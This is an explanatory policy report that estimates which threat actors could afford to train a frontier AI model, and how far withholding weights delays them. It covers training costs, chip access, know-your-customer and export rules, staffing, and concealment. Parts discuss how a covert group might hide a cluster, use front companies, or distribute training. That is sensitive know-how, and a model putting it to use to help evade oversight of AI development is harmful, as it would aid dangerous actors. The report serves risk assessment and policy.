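# Which threat actors could train a frontier AI model themselves, and which are held back when weights are withheld

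## The question and how to answer it for a given actor

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable at a given date. Training one takes more money, chips and skill than all but a few organizations have. Anyone with a copy of a finished model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run or alter it with far fewer resources. Governments and AI companies therefore argue about whether developers should publish weights or keep them private. If a hostile group could never pay for training, the developer's choice may determine whether it gets the model at all. The choice matters much less if the group could pay or could find an equally good model elsewhere.

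### Weights, training and release

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of calculations. Its weights are the numbers in those calculations that determine which output a given input produces. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has at least two trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

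Developers set these numbers in two stages. In pretraining, they feed the model a vast quantity of text, trillions of word fragments in the largest cases, and have it predict each next fragment. An algorithm repeatedly compares the guesses with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later guesses. The resulting model continues text fluently and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it follows instructions unreliably. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes the second stage, post-training, as further training that steers the model towards answers that people rate highly. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

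A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still sell access to it. Customers send their questions to the company's servers, and the company monitors and filters the traffic and closes accounts that misuse the service. Once the weights are published, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model unobserved. They can also remove its refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further at a small fraction of the original cost. The developer cannot take the weights back. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, gives the example of Mistral, which released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could remove it.

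"Open-weight" here means that anyone may download the model's weights. "Withholding weights" means keeping them private, whether or not the developer sells the model as an online service. Between these, a developer may give the weights only to vetted researchers or widen access in stages. A developer may also release the training data and code along with the weights, which Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls "open source". The weights are what matter for the question of cost, because whoever has them has what the training money bought.

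### The argument that withholding is futile

Kimi K3 intensified this dispute in July 2026. The model nearly matched the best American systems at a fraction of their cost, and the Trump administration considered action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by early August. The signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights and warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

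Others go further and argue that a dangerous capability will spread whatever any one developer does, so a developer who withholds weights gives up the benefits of openness and gains almost no safety.

Part of the case is that weights can leak. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2024 essay that America's adversaries are good at espionage and that stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive is fairly easy. He added, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*, that most technology companies do little to make such theft harder. Models have grown since then, but at one byte per weight even Kimi K3 would fit on a portable drive, at about two terabytes. Seger and colleagues also expected frequent leaks. They cited LLaMA, whose weights reached the public internet within about a week, although Meta had given them only to approved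 researchers. The LLaMA leak is weaker evidence about weights that never leave a developer's own servers, because Meta had already sent copies out.

The rest of the case is that if a second laboratory reaches the same capability some months later and publishes its weights, the first laboratory's restraint has delayed access by only those months. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls Chinese companies "fast followers to the frontier", and they have published weights to win trust and users abroad. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made a related point when arguing against a proposed American regulator. China "will not adopt the same constraints", he wrote in remarks quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). In 2024 the analyst Josep Bori had already said in Verdict's *will US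 export curbs on proprietary AI models be effective?* that the genie seemed to be out of the bottle.

The competitor half of the argument has a gap, because a laboratory that catches up gains the capability only for itself. Everyone else gains it only if that laboratory publishes its weights, a decision that the company or its government can reverse. Open releases from China have so far continued despite repeated predictions of a clampdown, as Webster noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). But on 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls that would cover the weights of the country's most advanced models, citing misuse by non-state actors as one reason. The draft's thresholds include two trillion parameters and 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) of training computation, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls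 could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The draft may change little, because it exempts technology already in the public domain and promises streamlined, sometimes automatic, licensing for open-source exports. Consultation runs until 15 November.

A larger problem is that "the capability will spread" doesn't specify which actors will get it. In Zuckerberg's version of the argument, closed models would fail to keep China out and would mainly disadvantage American allies and smaller organizations. But if closure shuts out a small company because it has no intelligence service or billions of dollars to spend, it should shut out a small terrorist group for the same reasons.

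Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, whose framework Seger and colleagues adopt, use the term "counterfactual possession" for how likely a would-be attacker is to get the relevant knowledge even if nobody publishes it. Publication adds little to the danger when that likelihood is high, but may add a great deal when it is low. The likelihood varies by attacker and capability.

Dario Amodei draws the line in much the same place in a statement that his company, Anthropic, published in July 2026. He mainly fears that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than America's, and he writes that whether anyone releases the weights is irrelevant to that danger. The most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret for its own army. He also fears misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may well be riskier than closed ones in this case, because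 guardrails are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. This distinction holds even though both sides have a commercial interest in the debate. Anthropic sells closed models, and many signatories of the open letter sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on.

It also changes how to read the more careful claims of futility. A writer at Just Security concedes that export controls "may buy time" but doubts that they can succeed once innovation has spread around the globe. That delay could be a few weeks for some actors and a decade for others, so whether it counts as failure depends on which actor one was worried about.

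### Two early answers, from 2023

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, a paper about AI persuasion, gave one of the first explicit lists of who could afford to train a large model. They noted that training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, had probably cost millions of dollars. They thought this was too expensive for hobbyists but affordable for many corporations and universities, "essentially all world governments", and potentially some well-funded terrorist groups. They added that anyone could rent the hardware to run an open model of that size for less than $20 an hour, and that a thief can copy stolen weights endlessly, unlike stolen centrifuges or uranium ore.

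Later the same year, Seger and colleagues gave a much shorter list, which did not include terrorist groups. They wrote that only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups realistically had the computing resources to train a frontier model, which then took $10–100 million of computation per run.

The two lists are compatible because they concern different models. GPT-3 was almost three years old when Burtell and Woodside wrote, and the fixed-capability cost, meaning the cost of reaching a level of performance that someone has already reached, falls quickly. Seger and colleagues cite estimates of at least $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and $450,000 for training an equally powerful model in September 2022, about a tenth as much. Over the same period, the cost of a frontier training run rose. An actor can therefore fall further behind the frontier every year and still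 become able to train a model that matches an earlier frontier. Asking whether a group "could train a frontier model" without specifying the level of performance and the date confuses the falling fixed-capability cost with the rising cost of a frontier run.

Both lists are also based on money and computing power. Burtell and Woodside did not examine whether a terrorist group could buy the chips, hire the engineers or keep the project hidden, so their "potentially" leaves those questions open.

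Seger and colleagues made a second comparison, which is less dated than the dollar figures. They estimated that Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had cost $1.7–3.4 million to train, while the hardware to run it rented for about $4 an hour. At that rate, $1.7 million would pay for about 48 years of continuous use. They also judged that one graduate-level course in machine learning teaches enough to fine-tune the model, although experience helps when something goes wrong. So they expected computing costs to keep many actors from training a model from scratch, but not to hold those actors back for long once somebody else had published the weights.

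### The checks, in order

Assessing any actor means first choosing a target, such as the abilities of the best model from a particular month, and then making four checks.

1. **The price of the run.** The final training run is the computation that produces the released model. The programme cost is larger, since it also includes experiments, failed runs, staff and data, and an actor training independently for the first time has to pay most of it. The sum to set against it is what the actor could commit to one uncertain project, which is usually far less than its yearly income.

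2. **Chips, staff and concealment.** Money helps only if somebody will sell or rent the actor enough advanced chips and if people who know how to train large models will work for it. Some actors must also hide the purchases, the building and the electricity. An actor can pass the first check easily and still run into trouble here. Amodei argues that China, which hardly lacks funds, cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because it makes too few of its own. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise holds that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

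3. **Cheaper routes.** An actor that cannot train a model may not need to. It might download a comparable open-weight model and fine-tune it, or train a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. It might steal the weights, or slip past the safeguards of an online service. Withholding one model's weights blocks only the direct download of that model. It makes theft necessary without making it impossible, and it does nothing about models that other developers have published.

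4. **The resulting delay.** Each route that remains open gets an estimate of how long it would take to deliver the target capability. For independent training, that includes the waiting time until the fixed-capability cost falls to the actor's budget, plus the time to assemble the project and carry it out. The shortest estimate is the delay, because a rational actor takes the quickest route. The baseline is open release, under which the actor could have had the weights within days.

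A hypothetical group would need eight years to train a given model itself, has no realistic prospect of stealing it, and can expect an open-weight equivalent in ten months. The group is therefore delayed by ten months if only that model's developer withholds the weights. If every other developer able to build such a model also withheld the weights, and the group found no other shortcut, the delay would be eight years. Anyone making a claim about "withholding" should therefore specify whether one developer or all of them are withholding.

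### Verdicts and actors

The delay decides between three verdicts.

| Verdict | How much later the actor gets the capability than under open release |
|---|---|
| Real constraint | Two years or more |
| Delay | Three months to two years |
| No constraint | Less than three months, or the actor already has a comparable model |

The cut-offs are conventions, but there are reasons for them. The lower one is there because estimates of this kind are too rough for a difference of a few weeks to mean much. The upper one reflects how long defence can take. Amodei describes protection against engineered pandemic viruses as a multi-year task in the best case, so an attacker held back for eight months would still gain the capability before the defenders had finished. Where defenders work faster, as when patching a known software flaw, a shorter delay could be nearly as useful as a longer one.

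A verdict covers only an actor's access to a model. As NTIA pointed out, someone who wants to build a biological or chemical weapon still needs materials, laboratory equipment and the skill to use them, no matter what information a model provides.

The actors fall into five classes. Terrorist groups generally have the least money and the greatest need for secrecy. Criminal organizations can be far richer, but they expect a return on their spending. Mid-sized states have budgets and legal institutions but may lack chips or experienced engineers. The major powers are the United States and China, though China is subject to export controls on advanced chips. The last class is wealthy individuals and private firms, some of which already train frontier models. Inclusion is based on what a state, person or firm could do with its resources and does not imply that it has done or plans anything harmful.

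## What an independent frontier run costs

Companies rarely publish the bill for a training run, so outsiders estimate it from the amount of computation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Everything before the last term converts the computation into hours of work for a single chip, and the last term prices those hours.

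A common rule of thumb estimates a training run's FLOP, its count of arithmetic operations, as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations to produce the model's prediction and about four more to compute the correction. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their weights for any one token, so the estimate counts only those active weights.

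Peak chip speed is the most operations per second a chip can perform. Denain and Wu use 989 trillion for the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market. Chips fall well short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilization is the share of the peak they reach, and Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining. They assume less for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, because producing text keeps the chips less busy. The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu assume a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00.

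Moonshot disclosed enough about Kimi K2, the predecessor of Kimi K3, to allow a cost estimate. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active, and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active weight per token, pretraining takes about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. An H800 at 25% utilization performs about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP an hour, so the run needs about 3.3 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $6.7 million. Two thousand chips would finish it in ten weeks.

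The utilization and price in that example are guesses. At 35% utilization and $1.50 an hour, the same run costs $3.6 million, and at 15% and $3.00 it costs $16.7 million. Such an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, even when the developer has published the sizes of the model and its training data.

If a developer states how many chips it used and for how long, the first part of the formula is unnecessary. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the South Korean company SK Telecom, gives a timeline of about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. That is 860,000 chip-hours, or $3.4 million at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. The developers took the chips and the days as fixed, worked out how much computation these allowed, and chose a design to fit. Any actor with a fixed budget could do the same, so a few million dollars will always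 buy some model, but not one near the frontier.

### The trend up to 2024

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) provide the historical baseline in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. From a database of 796 notable models, they selected 41 that were released between late 2015 and the end of 2023 and ranked among the ten most compute-intensive models at release. They priced the final training runs in two ways.

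The simpler method multiplies chip-hours by the cloud rental price at the time. Their preferred method, amortized cost, counts only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. They estimate that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year because newer chips do more for the same money. The cost of a three-month run therefore includes about 8% of the hardware's value at the start of the run.

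The most expensive publicly announced runs were OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million amortized, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. The amortized cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5 times a year, so the trend is more reliable than any single cost estimate. If the trend continued from GPT-4, a frontier run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Cottier and colleagues noted that Dario Amodei expected developers to spend close to that much on a single run as early as 2024.

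The amortized figure understates what a newcomer that can't rent chips would have to spend. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the amortized cost of the run. A company that trains models all year can spread that cost over many runs. An actor that wanted only one model, and couldn't rent the chips or resell them afterwards, would need the whole $800 million.

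They also estimated the full development cost of four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B). They multiplied the computation of the final run by 1.2 to 4 to cover experiments, failed attempts and evaluation. They then added the pay of everyone listed as a contributor in the developers' papers, assuming that a typical contributor gave a fifth of their working time and cost $330,000 a year. Research and development staff accounted for 29–49% of the total, computing hardware for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%.

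The staff share of the cost depends heavily on equity, which American laboratories grant generously. Without equity, the staff share falls to 19–33%. That lower range is probably the better guide for a government or a clandestine group, which has no stock to offer, though such an employer might have to pay more in cash.

### Mistaking the final run for the whole cost

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million, perhaps the best-known price in this field. It multiplied about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated that the sum left out its earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated it as the cost of building the model.

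In November 2025, reports put the training cost of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot built on K2, at $4.6 million. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that this was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

Either number could be the price of a final run, and the $4.6 million falls within the range worked out above for K2's pretraining. But anyone who treats either as the cost of the whole programme will conclude that many groups could afford to build such a model, including some that could not pay for the experiments leading up to the final run.

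Denain and Wu measured the size of the missing part by comparing what three companies spent on final runs with their total spending on computation for research and development, which excludes the cost of serving customers. They relied on an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI. They had better evidence for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

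| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | R&D compute per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $8 |

The totals for the Chinese companies come from their filings, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the final runs with the formula. They matched each company's spending to the models it released a quarter later, since the computation comes months before the release. They then repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing the utilization, the chip price and any undisclosed FLOP counts at random from plausible ranges. Each repetition used the same utilization and chip price for every model, so errors in those two numbers shift all the estimates in the same direction and do not average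 out.

These estimates have wide error bars. A single MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and the upper figure is more than a third of the company's R&D compute spending for the year. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending that went to final training runs to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This estimate is probably too low, because it excludes the video models from the final runs but not from the total.

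The article also gives two utilization ranges for reinforcement learning, 5–20% in its main text and 1–10% in its appendix, and the lower range would raise the estimated cost of the final runs. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid outside suppliers for computing, so its true R&D spending was probably higher and the share for final runs lower. None of this changes the basic finding that final runs accounted for a minority of spending at all three companies.

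It is less clear which of these ratios an outsider should expect. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can read what the leaders publish, study their models, train on their outputs, or know that something is possible. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Cottier and colleagues' factor of 1.2 to 4 is lower than all three ratios, but it counts only the computation used for one model, whereas Denain and Wu count a company's whole research effort, including work on models it never released.

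An actor that wanted only one model and copied a published recipe without mistakes could in principle get close to the low factor. An inexperienced team's first attempt seems more likely to have a higher one, though nobody has measured this. The two Chinese ratios, roughly four to eight dollars of R&D compute per dollar of final run, are a reasonable middle estimate. At those ratios, DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million final run would imply $25–45 million of compute, before salaries.

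### A rough price for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the natural example of a close follower in 2026. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI says the model trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models in the comparison. The company gives the number of weights, 2.8 trillion, but not the training run's token count, chip-hours or cost.

The most useful clue is a Bloomberg report, relayed by The Next Web, that Moonshot trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba disputes the type of chip but not the arrangement. Nobody has said how long the run took. A 90-day run would use 43.2 million chip-hours and cost about $86 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

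The 90-day figure can be checked against K3's size. Moonshot AI's model card for K3 lists 104 billion active weights, about three times as many as K2 has. At 25% utilization, 20,000 H800-class chips would perform about 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, enough to pretrain K3 on about 62 trillion tokens, four times K2's training data. If Moonshot had only doubled the data, pretraining would have taken about 45 days and cost $43 million. The remaining time could have gone to reinforcement learning, which Moonshot expanded for K3, according to a summary of the technical report in arxiviq's *Kimi K3*.

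$86 million looks like a fairly generous but not unreasonable estimate for the final run. A 45-day run at $1.50 per chip-hour would cost $32 million, and a 120-day run at $3.00 would cost $173 million. A run at the 10^26 FLOP threshold in China's draft export rules would cost about $225 million on the same chips at $2.00 per chip-hour.

K3 could cost anyone else more to train, for two reasons. First, Moonshot says its new design and its training and data recipes give about 2.5 times K2's scaling efficiency. A newcomer with only K2's methods would need about 2.5 times as much computation for the same result, which would raise the rental bill from $86 million to about $215 million. Second, a newcomer might have to buy its chips. Rental estimates are about twice the amortized cost on average, and GPT-4's hardware cost twenty times the amortized cost of its run. By that crude comparison, buying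 a cluster like K3's would cost about ten times the $86 million rental bill, or nearly $900 million.

Michael Kratsios, a White House official, claimed without giving evidence that Moonshot trained K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If that is true, reaching K3's level without help from a stronger model would cost more than K3 did.

### What the leaders spend

The leading developers spend far more. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold each year, and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI cites optimistic projections that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion in 2025, before depreciation, interest and tax, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Those figures imply total costs of $9.7 billion, about as much as the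 company now spends on compute in three months.

The gap in chips is just as wide. Based on OpenAI's disclosed electricity capacity, Epoch AI estimates that the company has computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s. If the cluster used to train K3 had chips of that generation, it had just over 1% of that computing power.

These totals include more than the cost of developing a model. Much of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers, and an actor that wanted a model for its own use would need little of that. If half of the current spending goes to research and development, which is a guess, that is about $20 billion a year. A quarter would be $10 billion. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. If that had grown as fast as its total compute spending, it would have reached $45 billion by 2026, but this is probably too high because serving customers takes up a growing share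 of the total.

The older trend gives some support for $20 billion. If 9.6% of that went to final runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, they would total about $1.9 billion a year. Cottier and colleagues' extrapolation puts the largest run by the start of 2027 at about $1 billion in amortized terms, and about twice that at rental prices. The agreement could be luck, since both numbers are rough, and the first covers a year's final runs while the second covers a single run. Still, an estimate for the leader in the low billions or below would be hard to reconcile with what Anthropic is spending.

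### Two reference budgets

The comparison for each actor needs a yearly cost rather than the price of one run. For the close follower, applying the Chinese companies' ratios to $86 million gives $380–700 million of R&D compute, with a midpoint of $540 million. Staff and data are extra, and a fifth of the total is a reasonable allowance for them. This is near the bottom of the range that Cottier and colleagues found without company shares, because spending on computation has grown so much since the models they studied. The same allowance raises the leader's $20 billion to $25 billion.

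| | Close follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A model like Kimi K3 | The best models of late 2026 |
| Final runs in a year | $86 million | about $2 billion |
| All R&D compute | $540 million | $20 billion |
| Staff and data | about $135 million | $5 billion |
| **Yearly budget** | **about $700 million** | **about $25 billion** |
| Plausible range | $200 million to $1.8 billion | $12 billion to $55 billion |

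The follower's budget is about a thirty-fifth of the leader's, and the gap in revenue is similar. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the average Chinese firm's revenue is about a thirtieth of the average for the two American companies.

Both budgets are for an actor that can rent chips. For an actor that has to build its own facilities, Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Both budgets also use 2026 prices for 2026 capabilities, and the cost of reaching those capabilities will fall.

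The midpoints are good enough for actors whose budgets are far above or below them, such as a state with $100 billion or a group with $10 million. For an actor that could raise a few hundred million dollars, the lower end of the follower's range is a safer test, because underestimating a dangerous actor is worse than overestimating one. Even the lower end may be too high for a team that copied a published recipe almost perfectly. With Cottier and colleagues' lowest factor of 1.2, the computation for a model like K3 would cost about $100 million. However, none of the three companies that Denain and Wu studied came near that ratio, even though all three already had experienced staff.

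## What money alone does not buy: chips, staff and concealment

The follower's budget of about $700 million a year is enough for a company such as Moonshot, which can rent chips, hire experienced people and work in the open. An actor wanted by the authorities could have the same money and still fail because it lacked chips, experienced staff or the freedom to work openly.

### Renting 20,000 chips

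A cluster of 20,000 chips, the size Moonshot reportedly used for Kimi K3, fills about 2,500 servers of eight chips each. The chips exchange results after every step of training, so the servers need very fast connections, and the building needs cooling and a large electricity supply. Renting the cluster at $2 per chip-hour costs $29 million a month. Using 10,000 chips halves the monthly rent, but the same training takes twice as long.

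The world has enough chips for this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s. The five best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half. That leaves at least six million, and the 20,000 an actor would need are about 0.3% of them. Much of the remainder isn't for rent, because Google and Meta use it to select posts and advertisements or because it runs other companies' models. But even if only a tenth were on the market, an actor would need about 3% of that tenth.

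The market is getting tighter, however, and a seller with a queue of well-known customers has little reason to take a risk on an unknown one. Epoch AI reports that rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026. Anthropic alone agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and grew a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 80% within five years.

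### What the seller has to know

Since 2021, the United States has tried to make cloud companies check who their customers are. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, describes a Commerce Department proposal that would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training by them. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as unfinished in a summary based on a copy from March 2025. A bill that two congressmen introduced in June 2026 would let providers report suspected misuse but not require them to, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

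However, export controls and sanctions already required American firms to know who their customers were and what they planned to do, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) points out. The Commerce Department believed that many providers collected identity details anyway, but another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, thought this might be "a pious hope". Americans may not knowingly rent even one chip to terrorist groups on the American sanctions lists.

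A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain foreign companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, and the embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cluster like K3's is about 27 times the threshold.

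Suppliers must keep records of how the data center checks who owns or controls its customers. If the data center can't or won't explain, the supplier must resolve this before shipping. A restricted company can't avoid the rule by having someone else train the model, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The rule mainly targets Chinese companies, and it sorts customers by nationality rather than by the danger they pose. It would not cover a criminal group using a front company based in an unlisted country and owned by people from that country. The group would still have to answer questions about ownership, which are the questions most likely to expose a front. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the same agency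 previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. A bill to give the agency clearer authority passed the House in January 2026 but had not passed the Senate by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.

### Who would do the work

Moonshot had roughly 300 employees when it released K3, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. If all of them earned $330,000 a year, the figure Cottier and colleagues assumed for a typical contributor, the annual payroll would be about $99 million. That is within the $135 million budgeted for the follower's staff and data.

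Finding the right 300 people is harder than paying them. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, credits K3 to an "extremely talented small team" whose research made up for much of its shortage of chips. A less talented team would therefore need more chips to achieve the same result, or might not achieve it at all. Google owns more AI chips than any other company, yet by the time K3 appeared it had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro for months because the model was missing its performance targets, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Decoder.

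Many programmers can follow a published recipe for a small model, but far fewer have kept thousands of chips working together for months, recognized early that an expensive run was going wrong, or designed the tasks for large-scale reinforcement learning. Companies compete fiercely for the best people with this experience. According to Epoch AI, when Meta was rebuilding its AI laboratory in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to top researchers and offered them enormous pay packages.

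A wanted organization has to recruit from the same small pool without advertising, and higher pay solves only part of that problem. The people it needs already have safe, well-paid work, and anyone it approaches may go to the police. Those who join risk prison and probably the rest of their careers. A front company could hire engineers who believe they are joining an ordinary start-up, but it would need plausible investors, a product, and managers who could deceive experts for a year or more. How often this would work is a matter of judgement.

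AI systems can now do some of the engineering. Epoch AI links the rapid growth in demand for leading models in 2026 particularly to coding and to "agentic" work, in which a model does a long task in many steps. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Customers evidently find these systems useful, but that doesn't show that the systems could run a training programme.

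K3 is more relevant to a covert group, because no company monitors what people do with a downloaded copy. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, judged that in agentic coding sessions K3 matched the best public models from the first quarter of 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that it cost an average of $0.94 per task, so thousands of tasks would cost far less than one engineer's salary.

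This probably reduces the number of programmers an outsider needs more than the number of experienced researchers, because a team can test code in minutes but may need weeks of computing to learn that it chose the wrong data or design. It also saves little money. Staff and data make up about a fifth of the follower's budget, so halving both would cut the total by only a tenth. For a group in hiding, the greater benefit is having fewer people to find and trust.

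Using K3 to help build a new model matters only if the new model would be better than any the group can download, because a group that wants a model as good as K3 can use K3 itself.

### Hiding a cluster

OpenAI's data centers had 0.6 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2024, for chips that Epoch AI estimates were equivalent to about 400,000 H100s. That is 1.5 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. At this rate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws 30 megawatts, about as much as 25,000 American homes, and a cluster of 10,000 draws 15 megawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's figures for the end of 2025 imply about 22 megawatts for the same computing power as the larger cluster. The 2,000 chips that could pretrain Kimi K2 in ten weeks would need about 3 megawatts.

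Anyone building a 30-megawatt site has to ask a utility for a connection, usually long before the first chip arrives. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so the site needs large cooling equipment, which is hard to hide from satellites. The chips can also be tracked. Nvidia now requires its official partners to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, and Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use. An intelligence service could compare such records with customs data, payments and satellite images.

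However, anyone who found the cluster would see a data center, and there are many of those. The world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025 would fill 600 to 800 clusters of this size. Neither a satellite image nor an electricity bill shows what the chips are computing or for whom. A covert actor might therefore do better to rent space in somebody else's building, where its cluster would look like any other customer's. The building would be easier to explain, but the actor would have to pass the seller's identity checks and maintain its cover for the whole project.

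The project lasts much longer than a three-month final run, because the research and development computing in the follower's budget would keep 20,000 chips busy for about 19 months. An actor could make the final run less conspicuous by spreading it over nine months, using 6,700 chips and 10 megawatts. A much longer run makes little economic sense, since a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months.

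Moonshot doesn't need to train in secret, so it can sign a contract with Alibaba, advertise jobs and ask a supplier for help when servers fail. A government can train in secret far more easily than a private group, because it controls the utility, the customs service and the police on its own territory and has to hide only from foreigners. A group that its host government is hunting must keep every supplier, landlord and employee silent or deceived for more than a year.

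### Many small sites instead of one large one

An actor could try to avoid these difficulties by spreading the training over many small sites that communicate over the internet, each of which would need few chips and draw little power. Companies and volunteers already train models this way, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reviews more than 100 papers on the subject.

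The main technical problem is slow connections. In ordinary training, every group of chips shares its proposed changes to the weights after each batch of data. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, each exchange would take about eight days over a typical home connection, and the whole training run about 5,000 years. A method called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes, which cuts the traffic by up to 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Developers can reduce the traffic further by rounding the changes or sending only the largest ones.

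Training becomes less efficient as it is spread across more sites. Using eight sites instead of one has the same effect as dividing the computation by 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data center to reach the same performance.

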